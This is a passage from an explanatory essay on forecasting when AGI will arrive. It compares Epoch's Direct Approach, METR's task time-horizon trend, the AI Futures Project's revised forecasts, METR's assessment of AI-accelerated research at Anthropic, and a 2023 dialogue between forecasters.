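The slowdown of 53 is the median from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. The poll's 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 290, and moving from one to the other changes the formula's compute estimate by more than nine orders of magnitude. Epoch's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a web page that turns the method into dates, describes the slowdown as perhaps the most subjective input. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring it by revealing text to volunteers one word at a time, asking them to stop when they were 90% sure of its source, and comparing their speed with the ideal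 judge's.

Liu made a rough estimate of the slowdown from a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after seeing perhaps 30 to 50 tokens from their partner. An ideal judge should have gathered evidence 5 to 14 times faster, assuming that the bots' error matched the scaling law's prediction for GPT-4. The evidence is thin, since the game used several models, but it suggests that Epoch's median is too high. The players were also casual, and trained experts should do better. With a slowdown of 10, the requirement in the example rises from 10^32 to about 10^37 FLOP.

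### The published estimate

Epoch's other main input is the length of text over which the model must escape detection. A typical scientific paper runs to about 5,600 tokens, and another staff poll gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000. The geometric mean of those bounds is about 21,000 tokens. With that length and a slowdown of 53, the simple formula gives a requirement of about 10^34 FLOP. When the research group Convergence Analysis ran Epoch's code in 2024, the median requirement was 10^36 FLOP.

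Barnett and Besiroglu treat such figures as a soft upper limit, because a model can be competent without passing for human. A Go program that beats every professional, for example, is easy to distinguish from a human by its moves. Developers may also find a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text so closely. Karnofsky defends the biological anchors with essentially the same argument. In early 2023, Barnett's central estimate was between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP, with 10^40 as a hard upper limit. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, by Barnett, centres the estimate on 10^32, give or take three orders of magnitude.

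Epoch's interactive model turns each upper limit on required compute into a best guess by moving it two-sevenths of the way towards 10^25 FLOP, counting in orders of magnitude. That was roughly the size of the largest training run at the time. An upper limit of 10^32 FLOP becomes a best guess of 10^30. The fraction is a judgement and doesn't follow from the derivation.

The model then projects future spending, hardware and algorithms, much as Cotra did. In 2023 its median date for transformative AI was 2036. That October Epoch raised its growth rates for spending and algorithms. The page now shows a median of 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch says these figures are the output of an extrapolation and not its staff's overall views.

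Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* shows how much the growth rates matter. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to grow by only 6% to 11% a year, and algorithms to improve more slowly than Epoch assumed. Their inputs moved the model's median from 2036 to 2065. Those rates now look far too low. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These figures cover the company's whole compute budget rather than one training run, but that doesn't explain such a wide gap.

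The date depends as much on the requirement as on the growth rates. Convergence Analysis started from a version of the model with a median of 2033. Requiring ten times as much undetected text moved the median to 2057, and assuming that judges are only two to five times slower than the ideal moved it to 2076.

### Passing for human and doing the work

The argument for the premise is that if a model's papers were worse than a scientist's, a judge could detect the model by its flaws, so a model that nobody can detect has no flaws that matter. This is convincing for an ideal judge but much weaker for the human judge whom Epoch substitutes. By the time a person with a slowdown of 53 reaches odds of 9 to 1, an ideal judge reading the same text would have reached odds of 9^53, or about 10^50 to 1. Some of the evidence that the person missed may be trivial, such as a slight preference for certain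 conjunctions, but some may be a faulty inference in the middle of a proof. The formula adds up both kinds in nats without distinguishing them.

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, liked the method but doubted this picture of human judgement. Sempere argued that people make mistakes as well as updating slowly, and take evidence for one side as evidence for the other. A model might also write almost perfectly human text with an occasional glaring error. The average evidence per token would then be a poor guide to when a judge catches the model.

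Readers who discussed Barnett's post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued that a paper is the end product of research, so its length may be a poor measure of how much thinking went into it. A physical law, for example, can fit on one line. They also argued that important papers go beyond all earlier ones, so a model could become very good at imitating the existing literature without being able to add to it, and that most science requires experiments.

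Barnett replied that language models already produced new work, such as poems, that went beyond their training text. Barnett largely agreed with the objection about experiments. The method was meant to predict when models could reason reliably over long stretches, and Barnett called the assumption that transformative AI would follow "questionable". This concession is substantial because the published dates are for transformative AI. If long, reliable reasoning is not enough for transformative AI, the method's compute requirement is no longer an upper limit on the compute needed.

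### How far the scaling law has to stretch

DeepMind tested its scaling law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, which took roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A requirement of 10^34 FLOP is about ten orders of magnitude larger. With 2022 methods, a training run of that size would also need more than 100,000 times as many tokens as Chinchilla had. DeepMind also fitted the law to ordinary internet text, not scientific papers.

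The fit itself was faulty. In April 2024 Besiroglu and others at Epoch reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and found that the original constants did not match it. Convergence Analysis put the corrected constants into the authors' code. The median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. (This code uses somewhat different assumptions from the web page, so its dates are later.)

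The correction also raised E from 1.69 to 1.82 nats, a change more than twenty times the reducible error that Epoch's median inputs allow a model. The method requires knowing how close a model is to E far more precisely than anyone has measured E.

E may also not be the true unpredictability of human text. As one LessWrong reader objected, it is only the limit for a particular kind of model trained on particular data. Barnett accepted that real models would probably stop short of the true figure, partly because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If they stopped 0.05 nats short, an ideal judge would catch them in about 44 tokens, and a judge with a slowdown of 53 would catch them in about 2,300. No amount of scaling would then produce an undetectable paper, so the formula would give no upper limit.

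Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* derives power laws from a model's width, depth and length of training, which gives some theoretical support for the shape of the curve. But a forecast over ten orders of magnitude also needs accurate constants, because a modest error in the exponent greatly changes the estimated compute requirement.

Yuxi Liu accepted the law but drew the opposite conclusion from Epoch. Liu calculated that, with 2023 prices and algorithms, a scaled-up GPT that could write an undetectable 4,000-word paper would cost about 200 years of world GDP. Liu concluded that the first AGI would not be a scaled-up GPT and would need better data, a better design or some other addition. Epoch's model can produce a date within a few years from similar arithmetic because it allows for cheaper chips and better algorithms.

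### Reasoning models and the method since 2024

The first addition was a new stage of training. Since 2024, developers have produced reasoning models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. This can greatly improve a model's mathematics or programming without lowering its error in predicting human text. It may even raise that error, since a model that writes pages of working in a style no person uses is easy to distinguish from a human writer.

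The Direct Approach cannot account for the gains from reasoning models, because its scaling law covers only training to predict text. Barnett and Besiroglu's argument does allow for them. Like the Go program, reasoning models are competent but recognisably not human, and their success is a reason to expect AGI with less compute than the formula requires. A forecaster who wants a date from the method now has to guess how much less, and Epoch chose its two-sevenths adjustment before these models existed.

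Prediction error may not be the best guide even for ordinary language models. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted scores on several popular benchmarks directly from the training budget. Their simple power law extrapolated better than the previous method. But it gives no date for AGI, because a forecaster would still have to decide which score counts as AGI.

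Barnett warned from the start that the Direct Approach would most likely be useless for forecasting transformative AI, but thought the existing models were probably worse. Epoch has kept the interactive model's page online, but switched off the interactive part in March 2024 and has logged no changes since. Epoch's larger forecasting model, *GATE* (2025), links investment to effective compute, and effective compute to the share of work tasks that AI can automate. The resulting economic growth then feeds back into investment. Epoch recommends GATE for studying broad patterns, but calls its numerical predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable". By November 2026, Epoch was also testing new AI models directly on its own staff's work.

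## Task time horizons: a measured trend and the threshold it must reach

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, also starts from human work. It times experts on software tasks and works out how long a task has to be before an AI fails half the time. That length is the AI's time horizon, and time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. A forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when AI will reach the horizon at which it could replace software engineers. The AI Futures Project has forecast this way since April 2025, and its dates have moved by years, first later and then earlier.

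### From human timings to a success curve

METR measures a task's difficulty by timing hired professionals, who have on average about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An AI agent, a model with tools and software that let it act over many steps, makes six attempts at each task. METR chooses tasks that a program can score.

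METR fits a logistic curve to the results. With human time on a logarithmic scale, the curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human expert, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The constant h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which p is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which p is 80%. If b is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours then has an 80% horizon of 3 hours, because halving the task length twice raises the odds from even to 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance.

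The horizon measures task difficulty, not the agent's running time. An agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

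METR compares AI with human contractors, whom it likens to new hires. Its tasks are self-contained, so the contractors know nothing about a project beyond their instructions and take longer than someone who works on it every day. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do a day of an experienced employee's work.

### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's first measurements, published in March 2025, showed the longest horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The horizon in August 2025 was far shorter than the eight hours that Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for expecting by then. Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

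METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) then changed the estimate by expanding the test set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR could not retest the oldest models. The estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one for the period since 2024 fell from 109 to 89, though the models were largely the same. On the new tasks, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. A forecaster can therefore defend any doubling time from three to seven months, depending on the period and the tasks.

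The human times are also a weak point, because METR measured them for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the others. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best contractors. If it did, the human times for those tasks are too short, and horizons are growing faster than the trend shows.

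### Cotra's forecast and the ceiling of the test

In January 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, suspected that growth had sped up and gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40.

In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Counted in doublings, this was already more than half the growth Cotra had expected for all of 2026. In March, Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, which would take about three doublings from 12 hours in ten months.

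Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks left that the model could not solve. The suite held 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, so METR could not tell whether the model's limit was slightly or far above the hardest tasks. In May METR added an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its graph, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

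METR tried to raise this ceiling in its November update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

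Long tasks are hard to time because five experts would have to spend a total of 500 hours on a 100-hour task to produce one data point. Open-ended tasks are hard to score because they need human judges, who are slower than a program and may disagree. METR's older tasks could all be checked by a program. Developers train models by reinforcement learning on the same kind of work, so leaving out open-ended tasks biases the measurement toward the abilities that developers have found easiest to train.

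The kind of task can affect the time horizon more than a year of progress does. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check than on METR's suite, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a far larger gap between METR's trend and work inside AI companies, using data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. At the 80% success level, horizons projected from METR's trend were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and the gap at OpenAI had widened between June and October.

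Naam's ratios compare company data with extrapolated METR horizons, because METR had no reliable direct readings at that level. Part of the gap may therefore come from the extrapolation, but METR's judgement tasks point in the same direction. A widening gap matters more to a forecaster than a constant one. If real work lags the benchmark by a constant factor of 33, it is about five doublings behind, or 20 months at four months per doubling. If real work has a longer doubling time than the benchmark, the delay keeps growing.

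### From twelve hours to two thousand

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours. Suppose that an AI with a 50% horizon of that length could replace software engineers. A 12-hour horizon would have to double about 7.4 times (log₂(2,000 / 12)) to reach that threshold. Counting from February 2026, this would take 30 months at four months per doubling (August 2028), or 52 months at seven months per doubling (June 2030).

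The 2,000-hour threshold is a guess, but a wrong guess seems to change the forecast date only slightly. Tripling the threshold adds 1.6 doublings, which take 6 months at the faster rate and 11 at the slower one. As with compute, the date depends only on the logarithm of the threshold, so a forecaster who is unsure whether engineers' work needs a horizon of one year or three can still give a fairly precise date.

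This depends on the error being small. A thousandfold error in the threshold would move the date by 40 to 70 months, about as much as the same error in the compute requirement moved Cotra's forecast. The starting point is also uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and at the faster rate, reaching 2,000 hours would take 34 months from the bottom of that interval and 20 months from the top. The date also depends on the reliability required. The best 80% horizon in spring 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes, and reaching 2,000 hours from there would take more than nine doublings, or 37 months at the faster rate.

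Seven of the 7.4 doublings lie beyond 16 hours, the limit of what METR's suite could measure in early 2026. The calculation therefore assumes that the pattern found on tasks of minutes and hours will hold for tasks of weeks and months.

It may not, because long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully divide the debugging of one failed test among several people, because each step depends on everything before it. But a team will often do a month-long project better with a written plan and separate pieces of work. Very few software projects are single year-long tasks in the sense that fixing one bug is a single hour-long task. If this is right, an AI that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the pieces. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because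 dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

On that view, the horizon should grow faster than exponentially once AI reaches tasks of a week or two, since each further doubling requires less new ability. Forecasters call this superexponential growth. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 22 months, compared with 30 if every doubling takes four months. The difference is much larger for a threshold of 200,000 hours, or a century's work, which the horizon reaches in 31 months instead of 56.

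The doubling times in this example are 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. They add up to 40 months, at which point the horizon is infinite. A constant doubling time never produces an infinite horizon.

That matters because an AI with any finite horizon may still be unable to replace engineers. It might complete any well-specified year-long task and still be poor at deciding which product to build or which result to trust. If the required horizon is infinite, exponential growth never reaches it, but the superexponential curve in the example does in June 2029, three years from now. The data up to 16 hours don't show which curve is right, so the forecast depends on which one the forecaster assumes.

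### The AI 2027 model and titotal's critique

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. A supporting model used two methods to estimate when AI would match the best human coders. One extended METR's trend to the time horizon this would require. The other estimated when AI would master a set of machine-learning research tasks, then added time for each remaining gap between those tasks and real engineering.

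In June 2025 a physicist writing under the pseudonym titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which mainly criticized the shape of the growth curve. *AI 2027* had given a large share of the probability to superexponential growth in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. Titotal argued that there was little justification for this particular curve, and that it fitted METR's past measurements poorly when extended backwards.

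Titotal also showed that, with this curve, the result hardly depended on the measurements. In the example above, infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months, so even a very weak AI is at most 40 months from an infinite horizon. An AI with a horizon of 12 seconds, 3,600 times shorter than 12 hours, would reach 2,000 hours in 35 months, only 13 months after the AI with the 12-hour horizon. With a constant four-month doubling time, the difference would be 47 months. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the assumed curve.

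The remaining objection was that most of the other inputs were the authors' own estimates, including the required horizon and the time needed to close each gap. Running thousands of simulations over those estimates made the result look precise but could not improve the estimates themselves.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, replied that month. He accepted several errors and corrected the model, but defended superexponential growth on conceptual grounds. He argued that skilled people can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that comes to match them must at some point reach an effectively unlimited horizon. He also argued that every AGI forecast depends on judgement, and that writing the judgements into a model lets critics find the ones they disagree with.

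The second argument is fair, and titotal's critique is an example of it in practice. The first argument is a reason to expect some acceleration before AI matches people at everything, but it does not show that the acceleration begins now or proceeds at 10% per doubling, and the date depends on both.

### How AI 2027's predictions turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each of their scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened by the end of 2025. They found that progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, further data had raised the figure to about 75%.

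The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at an annual rate of about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. The authors also judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than they had predicted, mostly because they now thought they had overestimated the effect in early 2025.

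Growth in the 80% horizon can be compared with two versions of the *AI 2027* prediction. It was 0.66 times the pace shown on a graph the authors had shared, on which the curve was drawn incorrectly. It was 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model that matched the scenario's speed. Critics who say *AI 2027* overestimated the growth of horizons and defenders who say it was on track may therefore both be using correct data.

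At 65% of the predicted pace, the events that the scenario places in 2027 would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### A threshold converted into compute

The AI Futures Project replaced its first model in December 2025. The new model forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It treats the time horizon as a function of effective compute rather than calendar time. The forecasters choose a horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model calculates how much effective compute that requires. A simulation then estimates when effective compute will reach that level, accounting for growth in chips and staff and for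 AI's own contribution to research.

Cotra derived the compute requirement from the brain, and Barnett and Besiroglu derived it from prediction error. The AI Futures Project derives it from performance on actual work, which is closer to the capability whose arrival it wants to predict. But it still relies on judgement to set the threshold horizon and the rate at which doublings become easier.

The new model's dates were several years later than those of the April 2025 model. This change was due more to better modelling than to new evidence. The authors now expected partly automated research to speed up progress before full automation by less than they had thought. Since then, each revision has moved the dates earlier.

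| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April changes came mostly from METR's data, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains. The forecasters adopted METR's new task suite and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which continued the faster trend since 2024. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

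If each doubling takes the same time, the lower threshold brings the forecast forward by about six months. The shorter doubling time brings it forward by more, 15 months over ten doublings. But both changes drew on Opus 4.6, which raised the measured trend and also led Kokotajlo to lower the threshold. Lowering the threshold when AI does well counts each good result twice, though a forecaster can reasonably learn from using a system that a shorter horizon is more useful than expected.

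### Speed-up and revenue as alternatives

By August the forecasters no longer wanted to depend on horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, listed two "huge weaknesses" of the method. They did not know which horizon, if any finite one, corresponded to an Automated Coder, and people strongly disagreed about how superexponential the trend would be. They added two other ways to set the compute requirement, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' software engineers.

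Their favourite was uplift, and their simplest version assumes that (uplift − 1), which is zero when AI gives no help, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

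The threshold is easier to reason about for uplift, because it describes how much faster a company's engineers would work. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, delays the date by less than four months. The present value is much harder to estimate. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR believed was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average answer of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, an Automated Coder arrives in 44 months if uplift starts at 1.04 and in 13 months if it starts at 4. Using uplift therefore replaces uncertainty about the threshold with uncertainty about the present value, which researchers can at least reduce with better experiments.

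All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But this agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because each method sets only the compute requirement and the same model then projects effective compute forward. A mistake in that projection would shift all three dates together.

The forecasters also disagreed more than their medians show. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, Brendan Halstead by January 2050, and Lifland by October 2070. They used the same data and model but chose different parameters.

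### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Three months later the AI Futures Project revised its dates again because of one report. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

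METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. The main public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

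Outsiders cannot check the case properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are compatible with one jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress, an interpretation that only the scores of unreleased models make hard to defend.

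Doubling the overall rate of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If physical compute and better algorithms each normally supply half of the growth in effective compute, and physical compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times as much labour, because that rate grows with the square root of labour. Cotra's range for the required increase in labour is four to nine times.

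New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which happens sooner when progress is fast. Cotra therefore estimates that the speed-up needed after several months of acceleration is perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement is suggestive, but Cotra's figure depends on the assumed balance between labour and experiments, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

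### The November revision

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. METR's numbers give a similar result directly, since 80% of a 0.9 increase is 0.72. Lifland and colleagues' own model had badly underestimated the chance of this. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. The acceleration also came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, although in February that scenario had been ahead of reality on measures including AI's effect on research.

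The authors now forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher, defined as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, a level close to AGI as defined here.

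They reached these dates in several ways. They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. They got late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated, and mid-2028 from staff reports of how much AI sped up their work. They also took the simulated futures from their August model, kept only those with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026, and got a median of February 2027.

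That last date needs caution because the futures that survive the filter are ones to which the model had assigned almost no probability, so they have unusual combinations of parameters. The acceleration may mean that those parameters are right, or that the model has the wrong structure, in which case its unusual futures are no better a guide than its typical ones. The authors looked for the cause of the miss but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem, but several of them start from Anthropic's own figures.

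Mowshowitz (2026) records in *Quickly, There's No Time* that other forecasters moved their forecasts earlier in the same weeks. Their agreement adds little evidence because they were responding to the same partly redacted report.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think people were reading too much into them. Tadepalli argues that growth in the compute available for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If it is, AI contributed less to the acceleration than METR thought, and the pace will depend more on chip supply than on AI improving itself.

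In the other objection, Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but questions the date for AGI. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything as further AI research. People with later timelines often expect a different obstacle at that step, such as the need to collect data in fields where experiments are slow and nobody can score the results automatically. METR's report covers only research inside an AI company, so it should change estimates of when AI research will be automated much more than views on whether automated research will quickly produce AI that is good at everything else.

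## The 2023 dialogue: one compute model, three forecasts, and transfer as the test

Tadepalli's second objection revives a disagreement from November 2023, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, brought three forecasters together for a three-hour written conversation. Daniel Kokotajlo then worked at OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy and Ege Erdil at Epoch. *AI Timelines*, by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, records their forecasts of when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely, which is close to AGI. The median forecast was 4 years away for Kokotajlo (about 2027), 13 for Cotra (about 2036) and 40 for Erdil (about 2063).

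### What the shared model left open

All three gave weight to the compute model in Cotra's 2020 report, as extended by Davidson to account for AI speeding up its own development. Kokotajlo had compared it with about half a dozen alternatives, such as polling scientists or extrapolating world output, and thought it was the best available.

Kokotajlo's estimate of the compute required was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's. He had lost confidence in the comparison with the brain, and he thought nearly all the training could use short tasks. A model trained on 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment might need only 100 million examples of tasks lasting a million seconds (about twelve days). Cotra had come to agree with much of this but expected developers to need larger models and more engineering. Companies had been slow to turn language models into products, and the products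 of 2023 were about what she had expected for 2021.

If growth in compute is about to slow, needing a few more orders of magnitude can add many years to a forecast. In 2023, developers could still scale up quickly by spending more on chips that factories already made. Once a training run cost tens of billions of dollars, they would have to wait for new factories and data centres. If, for example, compute grew by one order of magnitude a year for four years and by a third of one a year after that, a requirement four orders of magnitude away would take 4 years to reach, and one seven orders away would take 13.

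Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do the remote jobs before the easy growth ended, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Cotra remarked that a gap like this is hard to argue about, because one modest piece of evidence that only one side finds convincing is enough to produce it. (The odds at 50% are three times the odds at 25%.)

Erdil said that if he believed the model, he would more or less agree with Cotra. But he gave only a 50% chance that in thirty years he would say a model like Davidson's had captured all or most of what mattered. Otherwise, he saw no clear route to AGI and based his forecast on the long waits typical of technologies that are possible but nobody has a plan for building. He gave a one in three chance that the wait would exceed 75 years and a one in five chance that it would exceed 175.

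Kokotajlo and Cotra therefore disagreed mainly about the numbers in the model, while Erdil doubted whether the model contained the right quantities. He could not name a missing quantity, but he had overlooked things before. He had once considered Cotra's evolution anchor a solid upper limit, then noticed that it did not account for a selection effect, since the calculation can only be done on a planet where intelligence evolved. The correction turned out to be negligible, but he could not have known that beforehand.

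Cotra replied that forecasters who used compute had come closest to predicting when AI would become interesting, and cited Moravec. Erdil pointed out that if human-level AI arrived around Cotra's median, Moravec's 1988 forecast would have been too short by a factor of about two. He accepted that more compute makes AI more capable, but doubted whether compute alone would be enough. We cannot tell from Moravec's record whether it is until AGI exists.

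### In-context learning and transfer

When pressed on what might be missing, the forecasters repeatedly mentioned two related abilities, in-context learning and transfer. In-context learning means picking up a task from the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Transfer means using what was learned in one domain to perform well in a very different one.

Cotra thought people had made too much of in-context learning in GPT-3. In a typical demonstration, a user supplied a few English sentences with French translations, and the model translated the next one. The model could already translate between the two languages, so the examples only showed it which task the user wanted. GPT-4 was already very good at coding and could learn the rules of some new games, but Cotra still considered it far below human level at this kind of learning. No language model could generalise nearly as far as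 the human brain, which evolved on the savannah and can run a company.

This was an important reason Erdil did not expect even a training run of 10^30 FLOP to produce AI that could replace people in most jobs. He expected the systems of the early 2030s to be excellent at some things and strangely incompetent at others. He cited a report that GPT-4, despite all its knowledge, could not play noughts and crosses.

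Cotra accepted the weakness and leaned slightly towards thinking strong transfer would not arrive within the decade, but did not think AI needed it to transform the world. Developers could train a model directly on machine-learning research, which would build in its coding skills. The model might be hopeless at anything far from its training, but it could still speed up AI research, which would produce more flexible systems within a few years. Cotra expected the lack of transfer to cause many small delays. Kokotajlo expected the same kind of AI but thought the delays would be short.

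The conversation produced a concrete test. Developers would train an AI to pick up new video games, using platformers, point-and-click adventures and visual novels. They would then give it a first-person shooter, a genre it has never seen, and check whether it plays decently after the equivalent of an hour's practice. Erdil said seeing this in 2025 would probably move him substantially towards the others' views. Cotra would have moved towards Kokotajlo's dates, but Kokotajlo did not consider the ability decisive.

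If AI had failed the test, all three would presumably have changed their forecasts much less. Cotra and Erdil did not expect AI to pass so soon, and Kokotajlo and Cotra thought AI could automate research without passing. The test's design also matters, since a system that has practised on hundreds of similar games demonstrates little transfer by learning one more.

### Hofstadter's law

Cotra and Erdil both thought Kokotajlo's timetable left too little room for Hofstadter's law, Douglas Hofstadter's joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil would normally multiply the forecast to allow for it, which gives longer forecasts longer delays, while Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years.

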